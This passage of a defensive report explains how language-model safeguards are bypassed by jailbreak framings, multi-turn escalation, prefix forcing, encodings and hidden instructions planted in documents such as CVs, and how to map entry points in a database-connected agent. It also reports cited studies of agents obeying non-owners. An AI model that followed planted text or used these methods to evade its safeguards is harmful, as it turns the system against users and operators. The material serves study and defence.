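# Prompt manipulation, prompt injection and input perturbation: how language model safeguards are bypassed, and how to assess and protect systems connected to databases

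## What these attacks are and where they enter a system

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers use these models to build chatbots, search assistants, coding tools and office software, and they set limits on what each product will say or do. Prompt manipulation, prompt injection and input perturbation use the text the model reads to get past those limits or to turn the product against its user. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy drawn from 932 research papers, calls these inference-time attacks, meaning that they enter through the model's ordinary input while it is in use and require no access to its training or internal parameters. Corrupting the training data or tampering with the model's files is a different problem, with different defences.

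### From prompt to answer

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including the developer's instructions, the user's message and any material fetched from elsewhere. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a prompt of $n$ tokens the model then computes

$$P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n),$$

which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. A whole answer comes out this way, one token at a time. Because of the chance element, the same prompt can bring a refusal on one attempt and the forbidden answer on the next.

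The probabilities come from training. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023), a guide for companies and authorities that the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) revised in January 2025, divides training into two phases. The model first learns general patterns from a very large body of text, and is then fine-tuned for particular tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than a hundred independent experts, explains that when the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, so that it does better.

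Safety training, which belongs to the later phase, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. It shifts the same probabilities that produce all other output, until a refusal becomes the likely continuation of a harmful request. The model contains no separate list of banned topics for another component to enforce. Refusal is therefore not guaranteed, and the model may comply when a request is reworded. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, harmful outputs have become harder to obtain, but users still sometimes get them by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

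The system prompt adds a further layer. It comes before the user's message and contains the developer's standing instructions, such as the product's purpose, the tone to use and the subjects to avoid. Operators can change it quickly without retraining the model, so they usually put rules specific to their organisation there. But the system prompt is still text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes how developers usually combine their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the answer as if a firm boundary had separated the two. Current models enforce no such boundary, so some operators also run a safety classifier, a separate model that checks inputs, outputs or internal activity and blocks what it classifies as harmful.

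In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the model's input as $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, where $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ is the user message, and $d$ is data segments such as retrieved documents, web pages and tool results. A well-behaved model follows $s$ and $u$, and treats $d$ only as material to work on. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the parts different weight, but the model still receives everything, including the markers, as a single sequence of tokens.

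### How outside data gets in

On its own, a language model can draw only on what it learned in training and what the prompt contains. With retrieval, software fetches passages from an outside store and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, a systematic review of threats to working systems, explain that this lets an organisation specialise a system with its own documents without the cost of retraining the model.

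Tools let the model take actions as well. The developer supplies a list of functions, such as one that looks up a record or one that sends a message, with a description of each. To call one, the model writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another request. A model that can act through tools is an agent.

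Moia and colleagues distinguish three kinds of deployed system. In a chatbot, the person types directly to the model and, they say, has full control over what it receives. In an integrated application, such as a marketplace page that summarises customer reviews, the software composes the prompt and the person may never see it. In an agent, the model works through several steps and chooses among tools as it goes. Their scheme also allows a chatbot to draw on a database, however, and the user then loses full control because the prompt can include text that other people wrote.

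### Who attacks whom

Prompt manipulation means framing a request, in one message or over a conversation, to get past a model's safeguards. An input that gets the model to provide what its safeguards should withhold is called a jailbreak. The user is the attacker and deliberately works around the developer's rules. The damage falls on the developer or on anyone harmed by what the user does with the answer.

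Prompt injection, also called "hint injection", is untrusted text that a model treats as an instruction. In Damianakis and Psounis's notation, the injection is direct if the attacker places the text in the user message $u$, and indirect if the attacker places it in one of the data segments $d$. An indirect injection sits in a document, web page, record or tool result that the model later reads. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate, without any access to the recruiter's system, has hidden a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it. Here a third party is working against the user, who may see nothing unusual.

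What such an attacker can achieve depends heavily on the tools available to the model. Of the 49 types of indirect injection in Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, 45 aim at hijacking a system or its tools, and the other four aim at disrupting a service. They explain that planted instructions are mainly effective where the model can act. Research has also shifted toward hijacking, which rose from 5% to 16% of distinct attacks between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2026. However, an assistant that can only retrieve information can still mislead its user. Alt and colleagues imagine a mobile game developer who hides a promotional instruction in the middle of a twenty-page datasheet and uploads it to a gaming forum. When teenagers search the forum with a language model, it warmly recommends a paid game, although free ones would have done as well.

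Input perturbation is a change to the form of an input, such as its spelling, characters or encoding, that alters the model's behaviour but lets a reader still recover the meaning. Alt and colleagues describe a social media platform that uses a language model to detect hate speech. A writer adjusts a post so that the model misclassifies it but human readers still understand it. The writer is working against the filter's operator, and the message reaches the people the filter should have protected.

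Perturbation is defined by the form of a text, whatever its purpose, so it overlaps with the other families. An oddly spelt message might be a jailbreak attempt, a planted instruction, an insult meant to evade a filter, or an innocent question typed in a hurry.

### The same words with different meanings

The terms for these attacks are used inconsistently enough to cause misunderstanding. Moia and colleagues observe that the literature often uses "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Iyer and colleagues found one well-known automated attack under 29 names across 376 papers. They extracted 6,366 mentions of attacks and, by merging duplicates and aliases, reduced them to 2,521 distinct groups.

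In Alt and colleagues' guide for the BSI, a user who bypasses protections trained into the model is jailbreaking it, while one who bypasses rules given to the model as instructions is carrying out a prompt injection. The guide groups both under one risk, direct prompt manipulation, and lists indirect prompt injection and perturbation as separate risks. The English version uses "instruction-tuning" for the operator's written rules, although the phrase usually means a form of training elsewhere. In the guide's worked example, the software adds such a rule to the prompt ahead of the user's message.

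Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, as an attack on the model's safety training to obtain content that the model learned to refuse. They define an injection by its mechanism, which is that the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. If there are no such instructions to override, the attack is not an injection, however the text is worded. The definition also doesn't depend on whether the text arrives in a chat message or in a document.

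The BSI's terms and the survey's agree on many cases. A customer who gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has broken only the shop's rules, which is prompt injection under either definition. The terms differ when the same rule is set both in training and in the system prompt, as a ban on dangerous content easily might be. The BSI's distinction depends on where the safeguard is, and here it is in both places. Damianakis and Psounis can apply both labels because they accept that the categories overlap.

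Other sources use "prompt injection" more narrowly or more broadly. Iyer and colleagues reserve it for attacks that arrive through external data, which excludes the customer with the support bot. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan), counts both direct and indirect input as prompt injection and lists the bypassing of safeguards as one of its effects, which makes a jailbreak a kind of injection. The meaning of "evasion" also varies. AISI Japan treats it as a separate type of attack, while the BSI uses it as the umbrella term for everything described so far. The BSI also uses it in the title of its later practical guide for developers and IT managers, which is summarised in Paganini's *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (2025).

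When a supplier claims that a product resists prompt injection, buyers and auditors can ask which text the testers controlled. A test in which they typed into the chat window is poor evidence about attacks placed in letters and web pages, and vice versa. When it is unclear which term fits an attack, it helps to ask who wrote the offending text and whose wishes it overrode.

### Mapping a system

Protecting a system, or judging whether someone else has protected it, starts with mapping where text enters and what the system's output can affect. AISI Japan's diagram of a typical AI system is a good first checklist. It shows the users, the application, the model, knowledge stores inside and outside the system, plugins, and the external systems that supply data or act on the output.

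An attack can enter through any source of text the model reads. The chat box and the document store are obvious sources, but Damianakis and Psounis list several that are easier to forget: tool results, messages from other agents, uploaded files, passages quoted inside a user's message, and memory that the system saves automatically from earlier conversations. They also rank the channels by authority, summarising the published policies of several AI companies. The model maker's hard rules and safety training come first, followed by the platform's system prompt, the developer's or operator's instructions, and the user's message. The easily forgotten channels have no authority, so the model should not treat anything in them as an instruction. Tool descriptions normally rank with the developer's instructions, but one that arrives through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models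 to outside tools, ranks with web pages.

This ranking is not a formal standard, and it describes how a model should treat text, which often differs from how it actually does. It is still worth including as a column on the map, because an attacker has an opening wherever a channel has more influence in practice than it should.

A source deserves only as much trust as the least trusted person who can put text into it, so an assessment should record who those people are for each source. Ownership is a poor guide to this. An organisation owns its case files, for example, but they contain a lot of text that outsiders wrote and staff pasted in.

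The next step is to find out what the model can read and what it can change. The permissions on the accounts its tools use determine this, regardless of how the designers meant the model to use them. David C writes that, in the worst case, an injection can do as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the tools. *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), by France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the BSI, therefore advises limiting access rights and keeping critical decisions under human supervision.

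The last step is to trace where the output goes. Some is shown to a person, some goes to other software that may act on it before anyone looks, and some returns to the model as input, as when an assistant saves a summary to a file and reads it later. AISI Japan's diagram also allows for systems that keep learning from what users type. The routes to worry about start at a source strangers can add text to, pass through the model, and end at something valuable or an action that is hard to undo.

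### A benefits office assistant

An imaginary benefits office has an assistant that answers enquiries the public submits through a web form. People can upload documents with their enquiry, such as a tenancy agreement, a payslip or a doctor's note. The assistant can query the office's case database to check the status of a claim, and it can send email, for example to ask an employer to confirm someone's hours. In Moia and colleagues' terms, it is an agent with access to both a database and tools.

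| Entry point | Who can write to it | Authority its text should have | What to expect there |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The office and its software supplier | High: it sets the rules | Careless wording; attackers try to override it from the other entry points |
| Enquiry form | Anyone | Medium: a request within the rules | Prompt manipulation, direct prompt injection, input perturbation |
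| Uploaded letter | The claimant, or whoever wrote the letter | None | Indirect prompt injection, input perturbation |
| Case record | Staff, and anyone whose words staff or software copied into the file | None | Indirect prompt injection left over from an earlier enquiry or letter |
| Delivery notice from the email service | The mail provider and recipients' mail servers | None | Indirect prompt injection |

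Malicious instructions in an uploaded letter can come from a third party or from the user. Suppose a landlord writes a letter for a tenant and hides in it a sentence meant for the assistant, and the tenant uploads the letter without noticing. This is standard indirect prompt injection, with the landlord working against the tenant. But a claimant could also doctor his own letter. That case does not fit neatly into Damianakis and Psounis's threat model, which pairs indirect injection with an outside third party, because here the attacker is the user. The likely victims are then the office and the other claimants whose records the assistant can reach. The defence does not depend on knowing which case has occurred, because the assistant should not treat text in an uploaded file as instructions, whoever wrote or uploaded it.

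The assistant can reply on the enquirer's screen, query the database and send emails. With all three connected, a stranger's letter can influence an email that goes outside the office, and the assistant can retrieve case records to include in it. Without the email tool, the same letter could still distort a reply or prompt an improper query, but it could not make the assistant email a record to an address the stranger chose. If the assistant had no database access, it would have little to disclose beyond what the enquirer had just sent it.

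The database account that the assistant uses to look up a claim may also have permission to alter or delete it. Moia and colleagues list prompts that lead a model to produce harmful database commands as a threat, and AISI Japan lists corruption of internal data as an effect of prompt injection. The map should therefore record whether the account can only read, and whether it can read one claimant's file or everyone's. If it can read everyone's, the assistant could become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them.

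The map also goes out of date. For now, the assistant sends email but does not read the replies. If the office later connects the inbox so that employers' replies go straight into the case file, it adds an entry point that every employer, and anyone else who learns the address, can write to.

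## Recognising manipulation in the user's own prompt

The user's message is harder to guard than a document or a tool result because the model is supposed to follow the instructions in it. The benefits office's assistant can ignore an instruction in an uploaded letter, but it would be useless if it ignored the instructions in the enquiry form. Its reviewers have to look at how people frame their requests, and most of the framings that bypass a model's safeguards also occur in honest messages.

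### Framings and the tendencies they exploit

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) groups jailbreaks by how they steer a model, whereas many earlier schemes grouped them by the harm they cause. For the study, 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, in two-hour sessions. The team labelled the 1,364 conversations by hand and found a successful attack in 185. Five of the paper's seven families of jailbreak concern framing. The sixth covers altered spelling and encodings, and the seventh, which the paper calls data poisoning, covers planting misleading material earlier in the same conversation.

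| Family | Learned tendency it exploits | What a reviewer would see | Successes in the Rome challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Staying within whatever role or genre the prompt sets up | A character, story, game or research project that does little except contain the request | 105 of 696 (15.1%) |
| Claimed authority | Giving weight to text that looks as if someone in charge wrote it | A claim of rank or of a special mode, with nothing outside the message to support it | 11 of 100 (11.0%) |
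| Persuasion | Reproducing human conversations in which people yield to reasons, praise, obligation or pressure | Argument or urgency that grows after a refusal while the request stays the same | 36 of 250 (14.4%) |
| Overload and misdirected attention | Concentrating on the most prominent task in a long prompt | A small sensitive part inside a large unrelated task, or fragments that only make sense once joined | 38 of 289 (13.1%) |
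| Conflicting goals | Trying to satisfy every instruction and to stay consistent with what it has already written | Rules about wording that leave no room to refuse, or a demand to set earlier rules aside | 74 of 624 (11.9%) |

Many conversations have several labels, so the rows overlap. Students who asked without using a technique succeeded in 7 of 110 conversations (6.4%), so framing seems to have roughly doubled their chances. The differences between the five families are too small to rank them, especially because the students chose which technique to try on which task. Minerva is a small research model, so its absolute rates are a poor guide to commercial products.

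Fiction has many legitimate uses, so a reviewer who flags every story will mostly flag writers and teachers. The reviewer can instead compare the detail the user asks for with the detail the story needs. A crime novel needs a believable forgery, but the method doesn't have to work.

Claimed authority is easier to deal with, because it can usually be checked outside the conversation. Giarrusso and colleagues call this family "privilege escalation", which in computer security means gaining access rights. Here the user gains only the model's cooperation, which becomes dangerous when the model has access rights of its own. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, chat channels and control of their own virtual machines, then had twenty researchers probe them for two weeks. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some were open to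 identity spoofing, though the agents also resisted several attempts at manipulation. The study was exploratory and gives no failure rate, but its distinction between displayed identity and verified authority is useful. If a message in the enquiry form claims to come from a caseworker, the office's login system can check the claim, while the model has only the message to go on.

Persuasion is probably the hardest family of manipulation to judge in a benefits office, where many enquirers really are desperate and facing a deadline. Their distress may justify answering faster or bringing in a member of staff, but it does not change whose records they are allowed to see.

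An overloaded prompt can also look innocent, since people with complicated lives write complicated enquiries. A reviewer can read the sensitive part without the surrounding task. If that part would be unacceptable as a separate enquiry, the rest of the message doesn't make it acceptable.

Manipulation that relies on conflicting goals is the easiest to recognise, because ordinary users rarely specify how an assistant may word a refusal. However, developers can create the same conflict by accident. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that requiring a one-letter answer suppressed refusal in the two open models it examined. A product that makes its model reply only with a category code may be suppressing refusal in a similar way on every request.

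Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 could recognise jailbreak attempts, using 91 conversations in which the attack had succeeded. From the user's messages alone, it identified 65.9% of them, and 78.0% when the researchers added their taxonomy to its prompt. It was much worse at naming the techniques, finding on average only 22% of the technique families that human annotators had marked, and 26% with the taxonomy. The test included no innocent conversations, so it can't show how often GPT-5 would wrongly flag honest users.

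### Why a series of harmless turns can succeed

A model answers each message in the light of the whole conversation. If $q_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, and $H_{t-1}$ is everything that both sides wrote before it, the reply is

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

as Zhang, Wei and colleagues write in *MT-JailBench* (2026). The user can therefore spread a harmful aim across $H_{t-1}$ and leave very little of it in $q_t$. The last message may contain only a pronoun and a request for more detail. Safeguards that work best when one message states the harmful intent openly have little to react to.

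*SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 272 studies, distinguishes contextual attacks, in which each turn is benign by itself, from gradual escalation, in which each turn goes a little further than the last. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn test conversations, confirms that prompts that look benign on their own can work as attacks within a dialogue, and that attacks succeed more often as the number of turns increases.

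*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal activity of two versions of Llama 3 8B during gradual attacks. One version had standard safety training, and the other had extra training, known as circuit breakers, that disrupts this activity when the model starts to produce harmful content. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from the activity whether the model was writing a harmful or a harmless answer. The probes were right more than 99% of the time on new single-turn examples.

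They then took five conversations that had ended in a harmful answer and fed the model each final answer with varying amounts of the preceding conversation. When the model saw only the last exchange, the probes usually classified much of the answer as harmful. That share fell as the researchers restored earlier turns, often sharply after just one. Putting the earlier conversation into a single user message gave almost the same readings, so the accumulated text seems to matter more than its division into turns.

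The extra training did little to help. In automated tests, 54.2% of gradual attacks on the hardened model succeeded, compared with the 3.8% average that the circuit breaker developers reported for unfamiliar single-turn attacks. The studies used different attacks and scoring, and the multi-turn attacker could take up to ten turns and backtrack up to ten times. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a defence trained on single messages may not work in conversations.

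Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report from May 2026, give more recent figures. They tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. This is a selection of their attack success rates:

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
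| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |

Conversation made most of these models easier to attack, but all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks much better in conversation than on single prompts. Single-turn results are therefore a poor predictor of how a model will perform in conversation, and can err in either direction. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy. Average attack success ranged from about 20% for gradual escalation to about 30% for role play, while the gap between the most and least exposed models was at least 79 percentage points within every strategy. For Grok, the reasoning mode, a setting the operator controls, accounted for a difference of 45 points.

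These rates describe models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, and Cisco deliberately included single prompts that were known to work well. There is another difficulty, which is that a longer conversation gives the attacker more chances. If single attempts on GPT-5.4 succeeded independently 2.74% of the time, ten of them would produce at least one success with probability

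$$1 - (1 - 0.0274)^{10} \approx 0.24,$$

which is close to its multi-turn rate. Turns in a real conversation aren't independent, so this doesn't prove that persistence explains the gap, and it certainly can't explain the Nova results. But it does show why a fair comparison must fix the number of tries. Zhang and colleagues did this for five published multi-turn attacks and found that limits on turns and retries, as well as the choice of judge, substantially changed which attack looked strongest.

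A reviewer should read the conversation as a whole. Suspicious signs include steady narrowing from a general subject to an operational detail, repeated requests to expand on the model's previous answer, and a return to a refused subject under a new description. The reviewer can also write down in one sentence what the user would have by the end, then consider whether the assistant should have provided that if asked for it at the start. Even then, the pattern isn't conclusive. A claimant who asks repeated questions about how the office checks income may be planning a fraud or may be terrified of making a mistake on the form.

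### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The best-known explanations of why safety training fails date from 2023 and 2024 and are based on models that their developers have since replaced. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that it fails in two ways. The first is competing objectives. A model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker writes the prompt so that refusing would conflict with the first two. The second is mismatched generalisation, in which the model's general training lets it understand a request in an unusual form that its much narrower safety training did not cover.

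*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* tested 30 ways of presenting a harmful request, including a control that left it unchanged, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The main test set had 32 requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so the developers had already worked on getting their models to refuse such requests. The researchers labelled every answer by hand. GPT-4 complied with about 3% of the unmodified requests and Claude with none, but each of the 32 requests succeeded on both models with at least one attack. On a further 317 requests, at least one of the three strongest attacks worked for 96% of requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

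The best evidence for competing objectives comes from smaller comparisons within the study. One attack constrained how the answer had to begin, and GPT-4 complied with seven of the 32 requests. With a neutral beginning instead, it complied with two. Another attack set rules that excluded ordinary refusals. It worked on eight requests, but on none when the rules were reversed. The particular constraint therefore mattered, and adding extra instructions was not enough.

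In tests of mismatched generalisation, GPT-4 could read requests in a certain encoding and answered some that it would have refused in plain English. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked this weakness because it mostly failed to understand the encoded requests. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not by itself solve the problem, and argued that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

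The researchers also found that Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it specifically against harmful role play. It remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack, and it refused a harmless request presented in the same role-play framing. An assessor who sees a product resist one family of attacks has learned little about its resistance to others, and should check whether the product also refuses legitimate requests that resemble those attacks.

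The researchers could only observe GPT-4 and Claude from outside, so their evidence for the causes is indirect. They also used the two ideas to design new attacks that succeeded, which shows that the ideas are useful but doesn't prove that they describe what happens inside the model. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes them as a prominent hypothesis and says that the specific reasons for failure are not yet well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new experimental support for mismatched generalisation.

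### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied which part of an answer safety training changes. They tested the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful instructions and compared them with the base versions, which had no safety training. The chat models nearly always began their refusals with the same stock phrases. When the researchers made the base version of Llama 2 start its answers with one of these phrases, its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base version of Gemma also became much safer. A model can therefore appear well trained when it has only learned to begin with such a phrase.

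The researchers then took harmful answers that another model had written and measured, token by token, how differently the chat and base versions would have predicted them. Most of the difference was in the first few tokens. A small piece of probability explains why that matters. For a prompt $x$ and a harmful answer $h$ made up of tokens $h_1, \dots, h_m$,

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\, P(h_2, \dots, h_m \mid x, h_1).$$

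Training can make the product very small by shrinking only the first factor. If the second factor stays as large as it was before safety training, little prevents the model from producing the rest of the answer once it is past $h_1$. Qi and colleagues confirmed this by supplying the start of the answer themselves. Llama 2's chat version completed a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when given five harmful tokens, and 57.0% of the time when given forty.

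Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse partway through an answer. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. A model that always refuses at the start also never produces the harmful middle of an answer for training to penalise.

To test whether safety training could be made deeper, the researchers trained Llama 2 further on 256 artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. The success rate of attacks using five fixed tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of attacks using forty fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. On the same set of instructions, attacks using optimised strings fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%, so shallow training probably explains only part of the model's weakness to them. The model's general usefulness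 score fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Organisations that adapt a model to their own data can weaken its safeguards, even when the data is harmless. In the study, fine-tuning Llama 2 on a harmless collection of database queries raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 15.4%. Limiting how far the fine-tuning could shift the first five tokens kept the rate to 3.2%, and the model learned the database task almost as well.

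Later work supports the finding about behaviour but qualifies what it implies about the model's internal activity. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard training method with one that introduces examples in stages. Across three models, staged training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, average suppression was 9.0 on the study's scale with staged training and 3.3 with standard training. Standard safety training was therefore still relatively shallow in 2026, but developers can deepen it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that as a model continues a harmful answer, its internal activity shows increasingly clear signs that the answer is harmful. These signs appear mainly when researchers insert one of the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn.

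### A direction for refusal

Inside a model, the activity at each token is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in that space. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models and subtracted the average activity for the harmless set from the average for the harmful set:

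$$r = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

This gives one candidate direction for each layer and token position, and they kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal. Removing this direction from a model's activity stopped the model from refusing many of 100 harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B responded to a request for the health benefits of yoga by saying that such information could be dangerous.

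This intervention requires control of the model's internals, which a chat user does not have. A smaller experiment on one 1.8-billion-parameter model links the refusal direction to prompts. Adding an optimised string to harmful requests strongly suppressed the refusal direction, and parts of the model that normally attend to the harmful instruction shifted their attention toward the string. Random strings of the same length left the refusal direction strong. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single string on a single model, that larger proprietary models might differ, and that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

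One of their results suggests that the direction doesn't account for all refusals. After they edited Llama 2 7B so that it could no longer use the direction, it complied with 79.9% of harmful test requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one. Something in how the model responded to the system prompt was still producing refusals.

Later research has considerably revised this picture. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in every model it tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and related behaviour, including declining a dangerous request and declining a question that lacks necessary information. The directions for these categories clearly differed, with typical similarities of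 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions differ mainly in how they make a model refuse, and that they act like a single control over whether it refuses. Removing the safety direction still left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% in categories unrelated to safety.

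A more important revision separates recognising harm from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises 2025 work by Zhao and others that found separate directions for the two, and showed that a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge in some layers, and found the same structure in five model families. When a jailbreak works this way, the model has the information it needs to refuse, but that information does not lead to a refusal.

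### How much each explanation accounts for

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) provides strong evidence against treating all jailbreaks as suppression of one refusal signal. The researchers trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether an attack would succeed, using 10,800 attempts covering 35 types of attack on five open models. Accuracy was at least 70% on types of attack included in training, and over 80% for three of the models. When one type was held back from training, average accuracy on that type was usually below 70% and often worse than guessing, although the classifiers transferred better on a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning. If all jailbreaks worked through one mechanism, a classifier trained on some types should also work on others. However, a small classifier can fail on new data for many reasons,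 so these results don't rule out a common cause.

The three accounts also answer different questions. Competing objectives gives a reason for a model to favor a forbidden answer over a refusal, and it fits conflicting goals very well. It can be extended to role play and persuasion, where staying in character or being agreeable conflicts with caution, but the controlled comparisons by Wei and colleagues did not test persuasion. Shallow training explains why a harmful answer tends to continue once it has begun, but it explains little about why a sympathetic story or a false job title stopped the model from refusing at the outset. The refusal direction shows where in the model a refusal can be switched on or off, but not why a particular prompt would switch it off.

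Mismatched generalisation is the most natural explanation for the multi-turn results, since circuit breakers were trained on single exchanges and failed in long ones. But almost any successful jailbreak can be described afterwards as something that safety training didn't cover, so the idea is only informative if it can be used to predict which inputs safety training will fail on. A failed attack doesn't show that safety training covered the case either. Hong and colleagues found that low attack success can mean that the model was unable to carry out a disguised request, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo and encoded text. Such a model may become less safe as its developer makes it more capable.

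The findings also conflict on whether a model still recognises a request as harmful when it complies. Zhao and others found that recognition of harm can survive a jailbreak, while in Bullwinkel and colleagues' gradual conversations it seemed to fade. The attacks were different, so both may be right. But Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes only on single exchanges, and Kirch and colleagues showed that such tools can transfer badly to unfamiliar attacks, so the fading might be partly a failure of the probes. This matters to anyone buying a safety classifier that reads a model's internal activity, because if recognition does fade, the classifier could do well on single messages and still miss a gradual attack.

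## Recognising instructions hidden in material the model reads

Reading the whole conversation does not always reveal why an assistant misbehaved. The user may have asked an ordinary question, while the instruction the model followed came from a letter, a web page or a tool result that the software added to the prompt.

### From misled chatbots to misled users

David C dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022 and links to two early accounts, by the software developer Simon Willison and the AI security company Preamble. Willison named the problem after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. Applications at the time typically put a fixed instruction, such as to translate a sentence, before the user's text. If the user typed a different instruction, the model sometimes followed that instead.

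Later that year, Perez and Ribeiro distinguished two aims. In goal hijacking, the attacker gets the model to abandon the developer's task for another one. In prompt leaking, the attacker gets it to reveal the developer's instructions. The distinction still helps in judging a reported incident. A leaked system prompt does little harm if it contains only rules about tone, but a lot if a developer has put a password in it. The harm from goal hijacking depends on what the model can do. In these early cases the attacker was the user, and mostly spoiled answers that only they would see.

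In 2023, Greshake and others described indirect prompt injection, which made the user a possible victim and meant the attacker no longer needed an account. According to Iyer and colleagues, the paper warned that such attacks could lead to fraud, malware and stolen information. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits that paper and one other with formalising the distinction between direct and indirect injection.

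Attackers now use hidden instructions outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), the security company Check Point recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detections between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of the prompts it observed. Detections can include failed attempts and false alarms, so they are weak evidence of how many agents attackers have hijacked.

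### How a model comes to follow planted text

The candidate in David C's example who hid a sentence in a CV might type it in white on a white background, where a person wouldn't see it. Software that extracts text from a file usually keeps the characters but drops their colour, so the sentence looks like any other in the prompt.

With $s$, $u$ and $d$ again standing for the system prompt, the user message and the data, the model computes

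$$P(\text{answer} \mid s, u, d).$$

The recruiter needs $d$ to affect the answer, since a better CV should get a better score, but does not want it to change how the model scores. The model handles both effects in the same calculation and has no separate inputs for text that may inform the answer and text that may direct it. Training has also made the model likely to follow instructions in its prompt, and the candidate has worded the sentence as an instruction.

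Developers do insert markers to identify their standing instructions, so Rijo (2026) slightly overstates the problem in *Explaining prompt injection* by writing that nothing inside the token sequence marks them. But attackers can write similar markers. Dziemian and colleagues found that text imitating a prompt's own formatting was among the attacks that transferred best from one model to another.

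A model can read planted text without acting on it. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, put a traceable code into planted text and followed it through 950 runs of agents built on five models. The models were exposed to the text in every run, but they differed in whether the text persisted, whether it was relayed to another agent, and whether the harmful action followed. An investigator who finds a malicious sentence in the prompt log therefore still has to establish whether the agent acted on it, which the log of tool calls should show.

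### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

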